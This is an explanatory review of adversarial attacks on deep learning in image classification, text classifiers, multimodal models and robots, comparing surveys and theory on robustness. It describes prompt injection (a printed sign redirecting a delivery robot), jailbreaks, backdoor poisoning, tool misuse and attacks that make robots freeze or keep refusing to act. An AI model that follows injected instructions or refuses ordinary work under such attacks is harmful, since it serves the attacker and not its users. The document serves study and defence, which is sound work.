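# Adversarial attacks on deep learning in vision, robotics and language: the failures that surveys report and the evidence for them

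## What an adversarial attack is

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to the input of a trained neural network that makes the network fail in a way the attacker wants. Researchers call the change a perturbation and the altered input an adversarial example. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. Deep learning uses networks with many layers. Such networks label photographs, sort and write text, and steer robot arms, and researchers have found ways to make them fail at each of these tasks.

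The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) dates the first publication on adversarial attacks to 2004. That year, Dalvi and colleagues changed spam e-mails to get them past linear classifiers, which add up weighted evidence from an e-mail's features. Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term used today about ten years later, in work on deep networks that was surprising for how small the changes could be.

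### Three cases

The standard example for images comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014). They shifted the values in a photograph up or down by the same tiny amount, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The altered copy looks the same as the original to a person. GoogLeNet, an image classifier built at Google, correctly labelled the original a panda but labelled the copy a gibbon with high confidence, as the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) recounts.

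For text, Jin, Jin and colleagues built TextFooler (*Is BERT Really Robust?*, 2019), a program that rewords a passage to change the label a classifier gives it. The rewording is designed to preserve the meaning, the grammar and the label a human reader would give. In an invented example, a classifier marks the review "the plot is a mess and the jokes fall flat" as negative, but marks it as positive once "mess" becomes "muddle" and "jokes" becomes "gags". A human reader would see both versions as negative. Jin and colleagues tested the program on BERT, a language model that many text classifiers are built on, and on two older kinds of network. *FireBERT* (2020), a paper on defences, describes BERT's failure under this attack as nearly complete on many benchmarks.

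The attack in the robot case uses a physical object, a printed picture. Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, gave a Franka robot arm the task of putting a slice of bread in a basket. The arm ran on a vision-language-action model, a single network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. When the researchers put the picture in the camera's view, the arm moved to a position they had chosen and stayed there. It resumed the task when they removed the picture and stopped again when they put it back. The instruction and the network's parameters stayed the same throughout.

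### The common formulation

One optimisation problem covers most of this. Write x for the clean input, y for the correct output and f for the network. Training relies on a loss L, a number that grows as the network's output gets further from the correct one, and adjusts the parameters to bring L down. The attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the input to push L up:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ in S

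Here δ is the perturbation and S is the set of changes the attacker may make. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, use this form for models that take several kinds of input at once, with a separate limit for each kind. They note that the plus sign must be defined separately for each kind of input. For an image it means ordinary addition to pixel values, while for text it can mean replacing tokens, the words or word fragments that a language model processes.

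Some papers instead look for the smallest change that alters the output. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) describe both versions of the problem in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*. The two are closely related. If the nearest adversarial example to an image is at distance 3, an attacker with a limit of 2 cannot succeed on that image, but one with a limit of 4 can.

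Researchers usually cannot solve either version exactly for a deep network. The search space is non-linear and non-convex, as Serban and colleagues point out, so a search can settle on a good change and miss a better one. This matters for every figure reported in the field, because a successful attack proves that a harmful input exists, while a failed one proves only that the particular search did not find one.

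### Which changes count as allowed

For images, S is usually a norm ball, the set of all perturbations whose size is at most ε (epsilon), the perturbation budget. Size can be measured in several ways. Suppose an attacker changes the pixels of a four-pixel grey image by 3, 0, −4 and 0 brightness levels.

- The L0 norm counts the pixels that changed, which gives 2.
- The L2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of 3² + 4², which gives 5.
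- The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one pixel, which gives 4.

An L-infinity limit lets the attacker change every pixel slightly, while an L0 limit lets them change a few pixels by any amount. An L2 limit allows many tiny changes but few large ones.

Goodfellow and colleagues chose L-infinity because an 8-bit image already discards any detail finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a sensible classifier should give the same answer for two images that differ by less than that at every pixel. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they allowed much larger changes of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 64 of the 255 steps. They argued that each pixel there amounts to "ink" or "no ink" and that people can still read the altered digits. That seems fair for digits, but a budget that large would be much harder to justify for a photograph.

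It is an open question whether norms are the right measure. Serban and colleagues mention one alternative, the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how much brightness moves within the image and how far. A printed pattern like the one in the robot case (an adversarial patch) does not fit the idea of a barely visible change. Han and colleagues limited the area of the patch and left its content free. In simulation, and with full access to the model, their attack made 77% of runs fail when the patch covered 2% of the image and 99% when it covered 5%, so a success rate means very little unless the attack's budget, here the patch's area, is reported with it.

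Words are discrete, so text has no equivalent of a tiny shift in brightness. S is therefore a set of edits, such as synonym swaps, that should leave the meaning intact. The attacker can limit the share of words that change, but the more important constraint is that a human reader would still give the original label, which no norm measures. If an edit turns "not bad" into "bad", the correct label changes too, so a classifier that switches to the new label has made no mistake, and counting the edit as a success would inflate the result. A sentence of 20 words with ten possible substitutes for each has 11²⁰ versions, roughly 7 × 10²⁰, so attackers search the set a piece at a time. Jin and colleagues report that the computation their program needs grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

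A robot or a game player acts many times in succession, and this changes both S and the loss. Researchers call one run of a task an episode and the learned rule that turns observations into actions a policy. In reinforcement learning, where the policy learns from numerical rewards, the quantity at stake is the total reward of the episode, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The attacker chooses a sequence of changes δ₀, δ₁, δ₂ and so on, each within its own limit, and tries to make the expected total as low as possible. (Some attacks aim at something simpler, such as pushing each action away from the one the policy would otherwise have chosen.)

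Schott and colleagues distinguish attacks that change what the policy observes from attacks that change the world it acts in. For example, an attacker who falsifies the sensor readings of a self-driving car about to change lanes does not move any vehicle, so the attack has an effect only if the car then acts differently. An attacker who makes the surrounding traffic speed up changes the situation directly. In both cases errors can build up, because the car is in a closed loop, where each action affects the next observation.

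A wrong output may also be harmless. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, attacked a model that divides each component of a movement into 256 steps. Shifting the output to a neighbouring step counts as a misclassification by the usual definition, but the robot arm moves almost exactly as before. They therefore wrote loss functions that reward the attacker for distance and direction of movement.

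### Threat models

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can change. The set S covers much of what the attacker can change.

An attacker with white-box access has the model's parameters and can compute the gradient, which shows how a small change to each input value affects the loss. An attacker with black-box access sees at most the model's outputs. Without even those, the attacker builds the attack on a different model and hopes that it transfers. Researchers call the many arrangements in between grey-box. Jain and colleagues sorted 65 works on models that combine language with images or sound. Of these, 36 assumed black-box access, 16 white-box and 4 grey-box, and 9 covered several levels.

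An attack called "black-box" can still involve a lot of access to the target. In the default setting of Han and colleagues, the attacker makes 2,048 queries for each of 100 updates, or 204,800 queries for one patch, and each query returns the robot's exact predicted movements. They report that fewer queries also work, but with lower success. Someone who owns a copy of the robot could get this much access, but a visitor to the warehouse where it works could not.

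An attacker may also not know what will happen next. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), a different team from the Wang and Han of the 2024 paper, let the attacker see only the first 40 frames of a run and then fixed the patch for the rest. The simulated tasks could last between 220 and 520 steps. Between 72% and 90% of runs failed, depending on the group of tasks. The attacker still needed information from inside the model.

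An attack is untargeted if any wrong output will do, and targeted if the attacker wants a particular output, y*. In a targeted attack, the attacker instead minimises L(f(x + δ), y*). Against a language model trained to refuse certain requests, the attacker may try to make forbidden content as likely as possible in the reply, in which case there is no single correct answer to move away from.

These attacks happen at test time, after training has ended, when the attacker can alter only the model's input. A training-time attack, or poisoning, alters the data the model learns from. It can make the model worse overall or plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger later activates. The attacker must be able to influence the training data but may not need access to the finished system's parameters. The term "adversarial example" refers to test-time attacks.

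Serban and colleagues caution that a threat model describes a hypothetical attacker, who may not resemble anyone in the real world. Whether the description is realistic depends on the application, how much effort the attack takes and whether the attacker has easier options.

### Two measures of success

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within a stated budget. The two percentages often do not add up to 100%.

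Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 images correctly, and an untargeted attack then makes it fail on 45 of those 90. The other 10 stay wrong. The classifier is still right on 45 of the 100 images, so its robust accuracy is 45%. Counting only the images it originally got right, the attack's success rate is 50% (45 of 90). Counting every wrong answer after the attack gives 55% (55 of 100), but this method would also give a 10% success rate to an attack that changed nothing.

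Robot papers often count in this last way, and their background failure rate is much higher. Han and colleagues define success as the share of runs in which the robot fails its task. In their simulated tests of OpenVLA, an open-source vision-language-action model, 23.5% of runs failed with no patch in view and 39.5% failed with a harmless picture of the same general kind. Their black-box attack reached 86.0%, so the optimised pattern itself added 46.5 percentage points over the harmless picture, which is still a large effect. The black-box method they compared it with scored 42.3%, under three points more than the harmless picture. On the longest tasks, fewer runs failed with that method than with the picture (60% against 67%), although 60% would look like a strong attack without this control.

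Under the same definition, any failure by the robot counts as a successful attack, even though the attack was targeted. Han and colleagues therefore also measured how many of the robot's steps matched the movement the attack was meant to produce.

Robust accuracy also has the weakness that it depends on how hard the evaluators tried to fool the model. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on attacked images to make it resist them. Its error rate was 17.9% on images made using its own gradient and 19.6% on images made to fool an older model without this training. The first attack was weaker despite using more relevant information, so its result overstated the model's robustness. Any figure for robust accuracy is an upper limit that a better attack can lower.

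### Kinds of evidence

Different kinds of evidence are needed to study different aspects of these attacks. Surveys record which failures researchers have looked for and found. Theory helps explain why the failures occur and whether a guarantee against them is possible. Digital experiments on images and text can establish that a harmful input exists within a budget, and physical tests can establish whether it still works through a real camera or microphone. Trials on simulated and real robots show whether a wrong output makes the robot fail its task. Attack tests of language models measure how often an attacker can obtain forbidden content or redirect an agent, and repeated tests of defences show whether they still work once the attacker knows about them. We can learn whether people carry out such attacks outside the laboratory only by observing deployed systems.

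## What the surveys count as failures in each field

The main surveys of adversarial attacks differ in which papers they include and what they count as a failure, so a reader cannot simply add their totals together.

### How the teams chose their papers

The best-known early survey for images is *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (Akhtar and Mian, 2018). Most of the attacks it describes make an image classifier give a wrong label. It also covers object detection and segmentation (the labelling of every pixel), and separately discusses attacks tested in real-world conditions, such as altered road signs. *Advances in Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision* (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021) covers work since 2018, mainly from peer-reviewed papers.

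*Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2019) collects work published since 2017 and analyses 40 representative papers. It sorts attacks by the attacker's access, the task, and whether the attacker edits characters, words or sentences. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) concentrates on defences. In their survey of learned control policies, Schott and colleagues separate attacks on the policy's observations from attacks on its environment.

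Three teams have recently surveyed robots and self-driving vehicles, which researchers call embodied AI. *Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides weaknesses by origin. Exogenous weaknesses come from outside the system, endogenous ones come from inside it (a worn part or a software bug), and inter-dimensional ones combine the two. The survey's outline has no section on how the team chose papers.

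*Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has the broadest scope of the surveys. It draws on more than 500 papers, many of them about vision or language models with no robot involved. In the abstract, the figure of 500 refers to the whole review, but in one sentence of the introduction it refers only to the papers from outside robotics. In either case, it is not a count of attacks on robots.

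*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) covers only robots in which a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data and reused for many tasks) helps the robot perceive, plan or act. It records 58 attacks and 61 defences up to 15 August 2026. Fifty of the attacks target the foundation model directly, three come from neighbouring areas, and five concern the surrounding software and networks. The team started mainly from two earlier surveys, checked their list against other surveys, and added newer papers, including preprints.

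They warn that their collection is not literally complete. Its 58 attacks do not include the 2024 attack on vision-language-action models by Wang, Han and colleagues, which is clearly within their subject.

Jain and colleagues had the strictest written rules for inclusion. They searched the Semantic Scholar database and accepted only peer-reviewed papers in English. Each attack had to target a model with a language model at its core and at least two kinds of input. They analysed 88 works, using 23 in their discussion of defences and listing 65 in a table of attacks and vulnerabilities. Requiring peer review should keep out some weak papers, but it also delays the inclusion of new work. Of the 58 attacks that Liu and colleagues collected, 30 date from 2026.

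The table of Jain and colleagues contains mistakes despite the team's written rules. It has 70 rows for 65 works because five papers appear twice, and two of those five have a different level of attacker access in each row. It also includes attacks from 2017 and 2018 on speech recognition systems, which the rules exclude. These mistakes hardly change the totals, but small differences between categories in such a table may come from how the papers were coded.

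Surveys also overlap. Both Jain and colleagues and Liu and colleagues count CrossInject, an attack that plants commands in several kinds of input to a multimodal agent. Although it appears in both totals, it is only one piece of evidence. A team that starts from earlier surveys is likely to miss the papers those surveys missed.

### The failures in each field

The table below gives the main failures that these teams describe. The third column shows the first thing the attacker changes.

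| Field | Failure | Where the attacker enters | Named by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | An object gets the wrong label or goes undetected | Image pixels, or a pattern on or near the object | Akhtar and Mian; Li and colleagues |
| Vision | A system tracking a moving object loses it | A few frames of video | Li and colleagues |
| Vision | A vehicle follows a false lane | Painted or projected road markings | Xing and colleagues |
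| Language | A text gets the wrong label, translation or answer | Characters, words or sentences | Zhang and colleagues |
| Multimodal models | The model describes an image falsely | Image pixels, or a reusable pattern | Jain and colleagues |
| Multimodal models | The model produces content it was trained to refuse | Text, image, speech or video | Jain and colleagues |
| Multimodal models | The model uses a tool, such as a calendar, without a request from the user | An image | Jain and colleagues |
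| Multimodal models | A hidden behaviour appears when a trigger does | Training data, or a component that many models reuse | Jain and colleagues |
| Learned control | The policy earns less reward | Observations, or the world the policy acts in | Schott and colleagues |
| Robots | A vehicle brakes for an obstacle that does not exist | Laser pulses aimed at its distance sensor | Xing and colleagues |
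| Robots | The robot pursues the attacker's goal | User's instruction, or text in the scene | Liu and colleagues |
| Robots | The robot freezes, or keeps refusing to act | Camera image, or words that set off its safety rules | Liu and colleagues |
| Robots | The robot drifts off course a little at a time | Training data | Liu and colleagues |
| Robots | Unsafe behaviour recurs in later tasks | The robot's stored memory | Li and colleagues |
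| Robots | Unsafe actions spread from one robot to others | Messages between robots | Liu and colleagues |

The teams disagree about whether a failure needs an attacker. Xing and colleagues include mechanical faults in surgical robots and the death of a worker at a Volkswagen plant, which they attribute to a failure of the robot's safety protocols. Liu and colleagues call it a safety failure when a robot misses an obstacle because of poor light, and a safety failure with a security cause when it misses the obstacle because of an adversarial patch. Only the second case is evidence about adversarial attacks, though the collision may be identical in both.

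It is also unclear how far an attack must get before it counts. An attacker can jailbreak a language model, which means getting it to produce something it was trained to refuse. When that model controls a robot, Liu and colleagues argue, the attacker still needs the planner to produce a matching plan and the robot to be able to carry it out. Many attacks that work on the text fail after that because the arm cannot reach the object, a collision limit intervenes or the robot lacks the skill. They therefore recommend reporting two rates for N test tasks:

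planning success rate = (tasks in which the plan meets the attacker's goal) / N

execution success rate = (tasks in which the final state of the world meets it) / N

Suppose a model agrees to a harmful request in 80 of 100 tasks and writes a matching plan in 60, and the robot completes 30. Someone who checks only whether the model refuses would report that the attack succeeded in 80% of tasks, but the robot completed only 30% of the tasks, or half of those with a matching plan.

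For multimodal models, the table by Jain and colleagues has a column for each attack's effect, but the entries use different measures, so they cannot be meaningfully averaged. Most are attack success rates, others are drops in accuracy or similarity scores, and one is "Consistently high". Even two success rates may not be comparable, because surveys copy figures from researchers who may have counted successes differently. Some robot researchers, for example, count every failed task as a successful attack, including tasks that would have failed without the attack.

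Surveys can also repeat contradictory claims from their sources. Xing and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to the nearly linear behaviour of neural networks in one section and to their non-linearity in another, with a different citation each time.

### One sign under four schemes

The teams disagree most openly about how to classify attacks. Suppose a delivery robot has orders to take a parcel to bay 2, but an attacker puts up a printed sign telling robots to leave parcels at bay 7. The camera reads the sign correctly, and the robot goes to bay 7.

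Many surveys classify attacks by technique. In prompt injection, an attacker places text in material that a language model reads, and the model wrongly treats the text as an instruction. This label covers both a sign posted inside a building and an instruction hidden in a web page. The grouping is useful for studying how language models handle instructions, but it omits that the attacker who posted the sign needed physical access to the building.

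Classification by technique also depends on how each team defines the techniques. Xing and colleagues, who list techniques under their three origins, describe prompt injection as a digital attack on what a model writes, and command injection as malicious voice or text commands that cause physical actions. The sign has the mechanism they describe for prompt injection but the physical result they describe for command injection, so two careful readers could classify it differently.

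Jain and colleagues classify by the attacker's goal, and they have four families:

- Integrity attacks make the model wrong about what it sees or hears.
- Safety attacks make it produce forbidden content.
- Control attacks make it follow the attacker's instructions in place of the user's.
- Poisoning attacks corrupt it during training.

The sign is a control attack because it replaces the user's instruction. The same card with different words could fall into another family. A false label that made the robot mistake a crate for something else would be an integrity attack, and text that led the robot's model to produce forbidden content would be a safety attack. Classifying attacks by goal helps an operator see what is at stake, but it requires a judgement about what the attacker mainly wanted. Jain and colleagues accept that many attacks serve several goals. They put one of their 65 works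 in two families, so their counts add up to 66: 20 integrity, 21 safety, 14 control and 11 poisoning.

Li and colleagues classify by capability. They picture a robot as a set of nested layers and match each layer to the simplest kind of machine that needs it:

1. Perception, as in a face-recognition door lock.
2. Cognition, as in a museum guide robot that holds conversations.
3. Planning, as in a self-driving car.
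4. Action and interaction, as in a robot arm or a humanoid.
5. The agentic system, which adds lasting memory, the use of software tools and the ability to change itself.

Li and colleagues' definitions would allow this failure to be classed as one of perception, cognition or planning. The sign reaches the robot through its camera, which suggests perception, but the robot perceived the sign correctly, and the perception failures they list are misperceptions. The robot's mistake was to accept the text as an order, which could be a failure of cognition, or of planning because the robot's goal changed.

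Liu and colleagues classify by the first trust boundary that the attacker crosses, meaning the first point at which the attacker can make some of the system's information untrustworthy. They define twelve such points, which they call attack surfaces, and provide an ordered list of questions for finding the right one. The sign goes through the list as follows:

1. Did the attacker tamper with the training or the distribution of the model? No.
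2. Did the text arrive through the channel where the user gives orders? No.
3. Did it come from memory, retrieved documents or the output of a tool? No.
4. Is it meaningful content in the physical scene that the sensor reads correctly? Yes.

The list stops there, at what they call the physical semantic environment. If the attacker had typed the same words into the robot's command window, the list would have stopped at question 2. If the attacker had used a light to make the camera misread a harmless sign, the list would have continued to question 5, which concerns raw sensor signals. The change of plan and the drive to bay 7 are later steps in the same attack.

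This seems the most useful of the four schemes for the sign, because it helps in choosing a defence. A more robust image encoder would not help a robot that read the sign correctly. A filter for malicious text might not help either, since an instruction about parcels is harmless in itself. As Liu and colleagues argue, the robot needs to track where each piece of text came from and what that source is allowed to change.

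The boundaries are less clear in practice than the questions suggest. Liu and colleagues call the distinction between scene content and raw sensor signals critical, but in their table they tag each paper with later stages of the attack as well as the entry point. Eight of the ten attacks tagged for scene content are also tagged for sensors. One of the eight is a study of printed instructions read by a robot, which is almost exactly the case of the sign. They acknowledge that assigning several tags to a paper takes judgement, especially for models that turn images into movements in a single step.

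### Whether failures spread outward

Li and colleagues argue that weaknesses in the inner layers spread to the outer ones, because every outer layer relies on perception. If the robot mistakes one object for another, it reasons from a false belief, makes a plan that does not suit the real situation and then acts on that plan. They conclude that greater capability brings wider risk, because each added layer gives attackers a new target and is also exposed to weaknesses in the layers it depends on.

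The claim about new targets is hard to dispute, since an attacker can only poison a system's memory if it has one. The claim about cascades is also plausible, and tests of multimodal models give it some support. Jain and colleagues cite a 2023 attack by Dong and colleagues, who optimised images against image encoders they had full access to and then tried them on commercial assistants. The attack succeeded 22% of the time on Google's Bard and 86% of the time on Baidu's ERNIE. Errors in an encoder can therefore reach the final answer, although how often they do varies widely between systems.

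An error inside a robot's system does not always cause a failure in what the robot does. A small error in a predicted movement can leave the robot's path almost unchanged, and a harmful plan has no effect if the arm cannot carry it out.

Liu and colleagues point out that a robot's actions also affect its perception, because a wrong movement changes what the camera records next. The model of nested layers is harder to apply to vision-language-action models, since one network handles perception, reasoning and planning and may not expose separate stages. Of the 58 attacks that Liu and colleagues collected, 25 target these models.

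### Where researchers have looked

Liu and colleagues counted how many papers involve each attack surface. One paper can involve several, so the columns add up to more than 58 and 61.

| Attack surface | Attacks (of 58) | Defences (of 61) |
|---|---|---|
| Model, training data and supply chain | 16 | 12 |
| User's instructions | 15 | 8 |
| Context and memory | 2 | 2 |
| Meaningful content in the scene | 10 | 5 |
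| Sensors | 29 | 20 |
| Stored picture of the world and the robot's position | 4 | 8 |
| Internal reasoning | 12 | 10 |
| Plans and goals | 17 | 22 |
| Actions, code and tools | 29 | 46 |
| Messaging software, networks and outside services | 6 | 2 |
| Communication between robots | 4 | 4 |
| Physical execution and availability | 5 | 18 |

These figures measure research attention, not how often anyone carries out such attacks or how much harm an attack would do. Liu and colleagues give the same warning, and suggest that sensors and actions attract many papers partly because researchers can easily build benchmarks for them. A surface with two papers could be very safe, very dangerous or hard to study.

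Liu and colleagues describe two peaks, at sensors and at actions, with 29 attacks each. The peaks overlap, since 15 attacks belong to both, and all 29 attacks in the row for actions also appear in at least one other row. In many of them the attacker never touches the action interface. An adversarial patch, for instance, enters through the camera and makes the robot move wrongly. The row shows that researchers care about what the robot finally does, and is not a count of attacks that enter through the action interface.

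The defence column also needs careful reading. Three quarters of the defences involve actions, but some have nothing to do with an attacker. REFLECT, for example, summarises what a robot has just done to explain and correct ordinary mistakes. Such a monitor might also stop an attacked robot, but its inclusion in the table doesn't show that anyone has tried it against an attack.

Memory is the clearest gap. The two attacks in the memory row are CrossInject and one that poisons the worked examples in a model's prompt. As Liu and colleagues describe them, neither corrupts a memory that lasts from one task to the next, yet they consider such corruption a growing danger. An ordinary prompt injection often ends when the injected text disappears, but a robot that has stored a false instruction as experience may retrieve it many times.

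The table lists six attacks on messaging software and networks but only two defences, its lowest ratio of defences to attacks. The gap arises partly because Liu and colleagues deliberately left out most conventional work on robot security. They found four attacks on communication between robots, at least three of which researchers ran only in simulation.

Liu and colleagues list a test setting for each of 58 attacks but do not calculate the share tried on real hardware. At least 16 of the attacks (28%) are listed as tested on a real robot. Adding one test on a mobile robot and one set of real-world trials raises the count to 18 (31%), and including looser descriptions such as "physical tests" raises it to 25 (43%). The entries do not give the number of trials, so a single demonstration counts as much as a long series. One of the 16 attacks stole security keys from a robot's messaging software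 and did not involve fooling a neural network.

The word "physical" can mislead in the same way. Li and colleagues list 29 adversarial attacks on vision systems and label 14 of them physical, meaning that the attacker alters something in the world rather than the image file. For four of these, they list only scenes from a driving simulator or a game engine as test data.

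## Why small changes mislead networks, and what can be proved

Researchers have not agreed on why adversarial examples exist. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) noted the lack of consensus in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, and Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) noted it again in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. Several explanations can be true together, because some concern the network and others concern the data. The mathematics of robustness guarantees is more settled, but the guarantees cover only some kinds of change.

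### Many small changes in one direction

Early explanations blamed the extreme non-linearity of deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued the opposite, that networks are too linear.

Take a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, here on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose that every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01 and that the attacker may change each input by up to 8/255, or about 0.03. The attacker raises every input with a positive weight and lowers every input with a negative one. Each change moves the score by only about 0.0003, but all of them push it the same way:

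3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96

If the signs of the changes are random, most of them cancel out, and the typical total grows only with the square root of the number of inputs:

√3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017

The attack is therefore about 55 times as strong as noise that changes every input by the same amount. If the score must move by 0.5 to switch the label, the attack switches it easily and random noise almost never does.

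In general, with n inputs, weights of average size m and a limit of ε on the change to each input, the worst-case change in the weighted sum is εmn. This grows with the number of inputs even if ε stays the same. It also explains why training on noisy images gives so little protection. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on images with random changes of plus or minus ε, it still got 86.2% of attacked digits wrong, against 89.4% for a network without such training.

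Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that designers build them from almost linear components because these are easier to train. The group's one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method, treats the network as linear and works on many deep networks.

The evidence against a purely linear account is fairly good. Attacks that take many small steps work better than the one-step attack, and Salvatore and colleagues take this as a sign that local non-linearity matters. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests the linear account more directly. Many networks are made of linear pieces joined together, and the linear account assumes that an image and its adversarial copy lie on the same piece. The paper found that they lay on different pieces, and that the path towards the adversarial copy crossed more pieces than a path in a random direction.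 It concludes that this falsifies the assumption, which seems right for the strict version of the assumption. But a line made of many short pieces with similar slopes is still nearly straight, so counting pieces does not show how far the network's response departs from a straight line.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, gave an alternative, geometric explanation. If the training images hardly vary in some direction, the boundary between two classes can tilt in that direction without causing errors on ordinary images. The boundary then passes close to the images, so a small change in that direction moves an image across it.

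### High-dimensional geometry

Gilmer and colleagues tested whether the geometry of the data could explain why small changes mislead networks. They trained a network to tell apart points on two artificial spheres in 500 dimensions, which had the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million random test points. They then searched for errors by moving points along the surface of their own sphere, so that the correct label could not change. On the inner sphere, the nearest error they found was on average 0.18 from the starting point, whereas the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. With fewer than 100 dimensions, they found no errors using the same search, though some may have existed.

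They also proved a limit that applies to any classifier for this task. If its accuracy on the inner sphere is p and there are n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve (0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.99 becomes 2.33). With 500 dimensions and 99% accuracy, the limit is about 0.10. To double that distance, the error rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000.

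This happens because nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to any equator. Even if the errors form a single cap around one pole, a cap covering 1% of the surface extends almost to the equator, so most other points are near its edge.

This limit does not apply to a classifier with no errors, so it does not make adversarial examples inevitable. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a nearly perfect classifier for the same spheres that needs only a modest amount of data. Two random points on the inner sphere are almost always about 1.41 apart, while two points on different spheres are about 1.64 apart. Linking all points closer than, say, 1.5 therefore connects the points on the inner sphere and leaves the outer points isolated. Gilmer and colleagues also found that a simpler network, better suited to spheres, learned a perfect solution when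 given enough data.

Other theorems reach different conclusions because they assume different data. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) recounts that adversarial examples are inevitable, even for a perfect classifier, if the inputs spread over the whole cube of possible values and no class is too concentrated, but not if each class occupies a small enough region. Photographs are probably closer to the second case, because almost every random combination of pixel values looks like static.

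### How much data robustness needs

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved for a simple model that a training set large enough for ordinary accuracy can be too small for robustness. The model has two classes with opposite centres in d dimensions and bell-curve noise around each centre. At the noise level they chose, one example is enough to build a linear classifier with at most 1% error. To produce a classifier that resists L-infinity changes of size ε, any learning algorithm, linear or not, needs a number of examples roughly proportional to ε²√d.

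The linear argument helps to explain the gap. The weights of a classifier built from one example are largely that example's noise. On ordinary inputs the effects of these noisy weights mostly cancel, but an attacker can change an input so that they all add up. Averaging more examples reduces the noise, which leaves the attacker less to exploit.

Experiments roughly fit this account. Schmidt and colleagues trained a network on attacked images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. It classified 47% of attacked test images correctly, about 50 percentage points below its accuracy on attacked training images. On attacked MNIST digits, test accuracy was around 90%, only slightly below training accuracy.

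In images of digits, nearly every pixel is either ink or blank, so rounding each one to black or white erases small changes. In a mathematical model of such data, a classifier with this rounding step needs no more training examples for robustness than for ordinary accuracy. Digits are therefore an unusually easy case, and a defence that works on them may fail on photographs.

### Whether robustness costs accuracy

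Training a network to resist attacks often makes it less accurate on ordinary images. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which this loss is unavoidable. The classifier sees one strong clue that matches the correct label 95% of the time, and many weak clues that each lean only slightly towards it. Averaging the weak clues gives over 99% accuracy. But an attacker allowed to shift every clue by twice the weak clues' average lean can make all the weak clues point to the wrong label, while barely changing the strong one.

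A classifier that wants 99% accuracy has to use the weak clues. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if its error rate is at most δ, its robust accuracy is at most

δ × p / (1 − p)

where p is the reliability of the strong clue. With p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong clue scores 95% on both. More training data does not help, because the conflict lies in the data's distribution.

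In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) split the robust error into the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong without any attack and the share that it gets right but that an attacker could make it get wrong. A training method can reduce the second share while increasing the first. Their method, TRADES, has a setting that controls this trade-off.

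Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that real image collections don't have the overlap between classes that creates the conflict in the example of Tsipras and colleagues. They measured the distance between images of different classes in four collections. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images from different classes differed by 0.212 at the pixel where they differed most, while attacks are usually limited to changing each pixel by at most 0.031. Classes in the other three collections were also well separated, once Yang and colleagues set aside a few duplicates and very noisy images in two of them.

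Their proof that separation is enough uses a classifier that gives each input the label of the class with the nearest member. Suppose images of different classes are always at least 2r apart. A cat picture is then at distance 0 from the cat class and at least 2r from every other class, so the classifier labels it correctly. After a change smaller than r, the picture is still less than r from the cat class and more than r from every other class, so it keeps its label. The classifier is therefore fully accurate and robust to any change smaller than r.

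However, this requires knowing every possible cat picture. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured finite collections, not every image the classes might contain. Separation is also a fairly weak property when distance is the largest difference among 3,072 pixel values, since even two similar photographs will usually differ a lot somewhere. The proof shows that accuracy and robustness are compatible on these collections, but it provides no way to train a network that has both.

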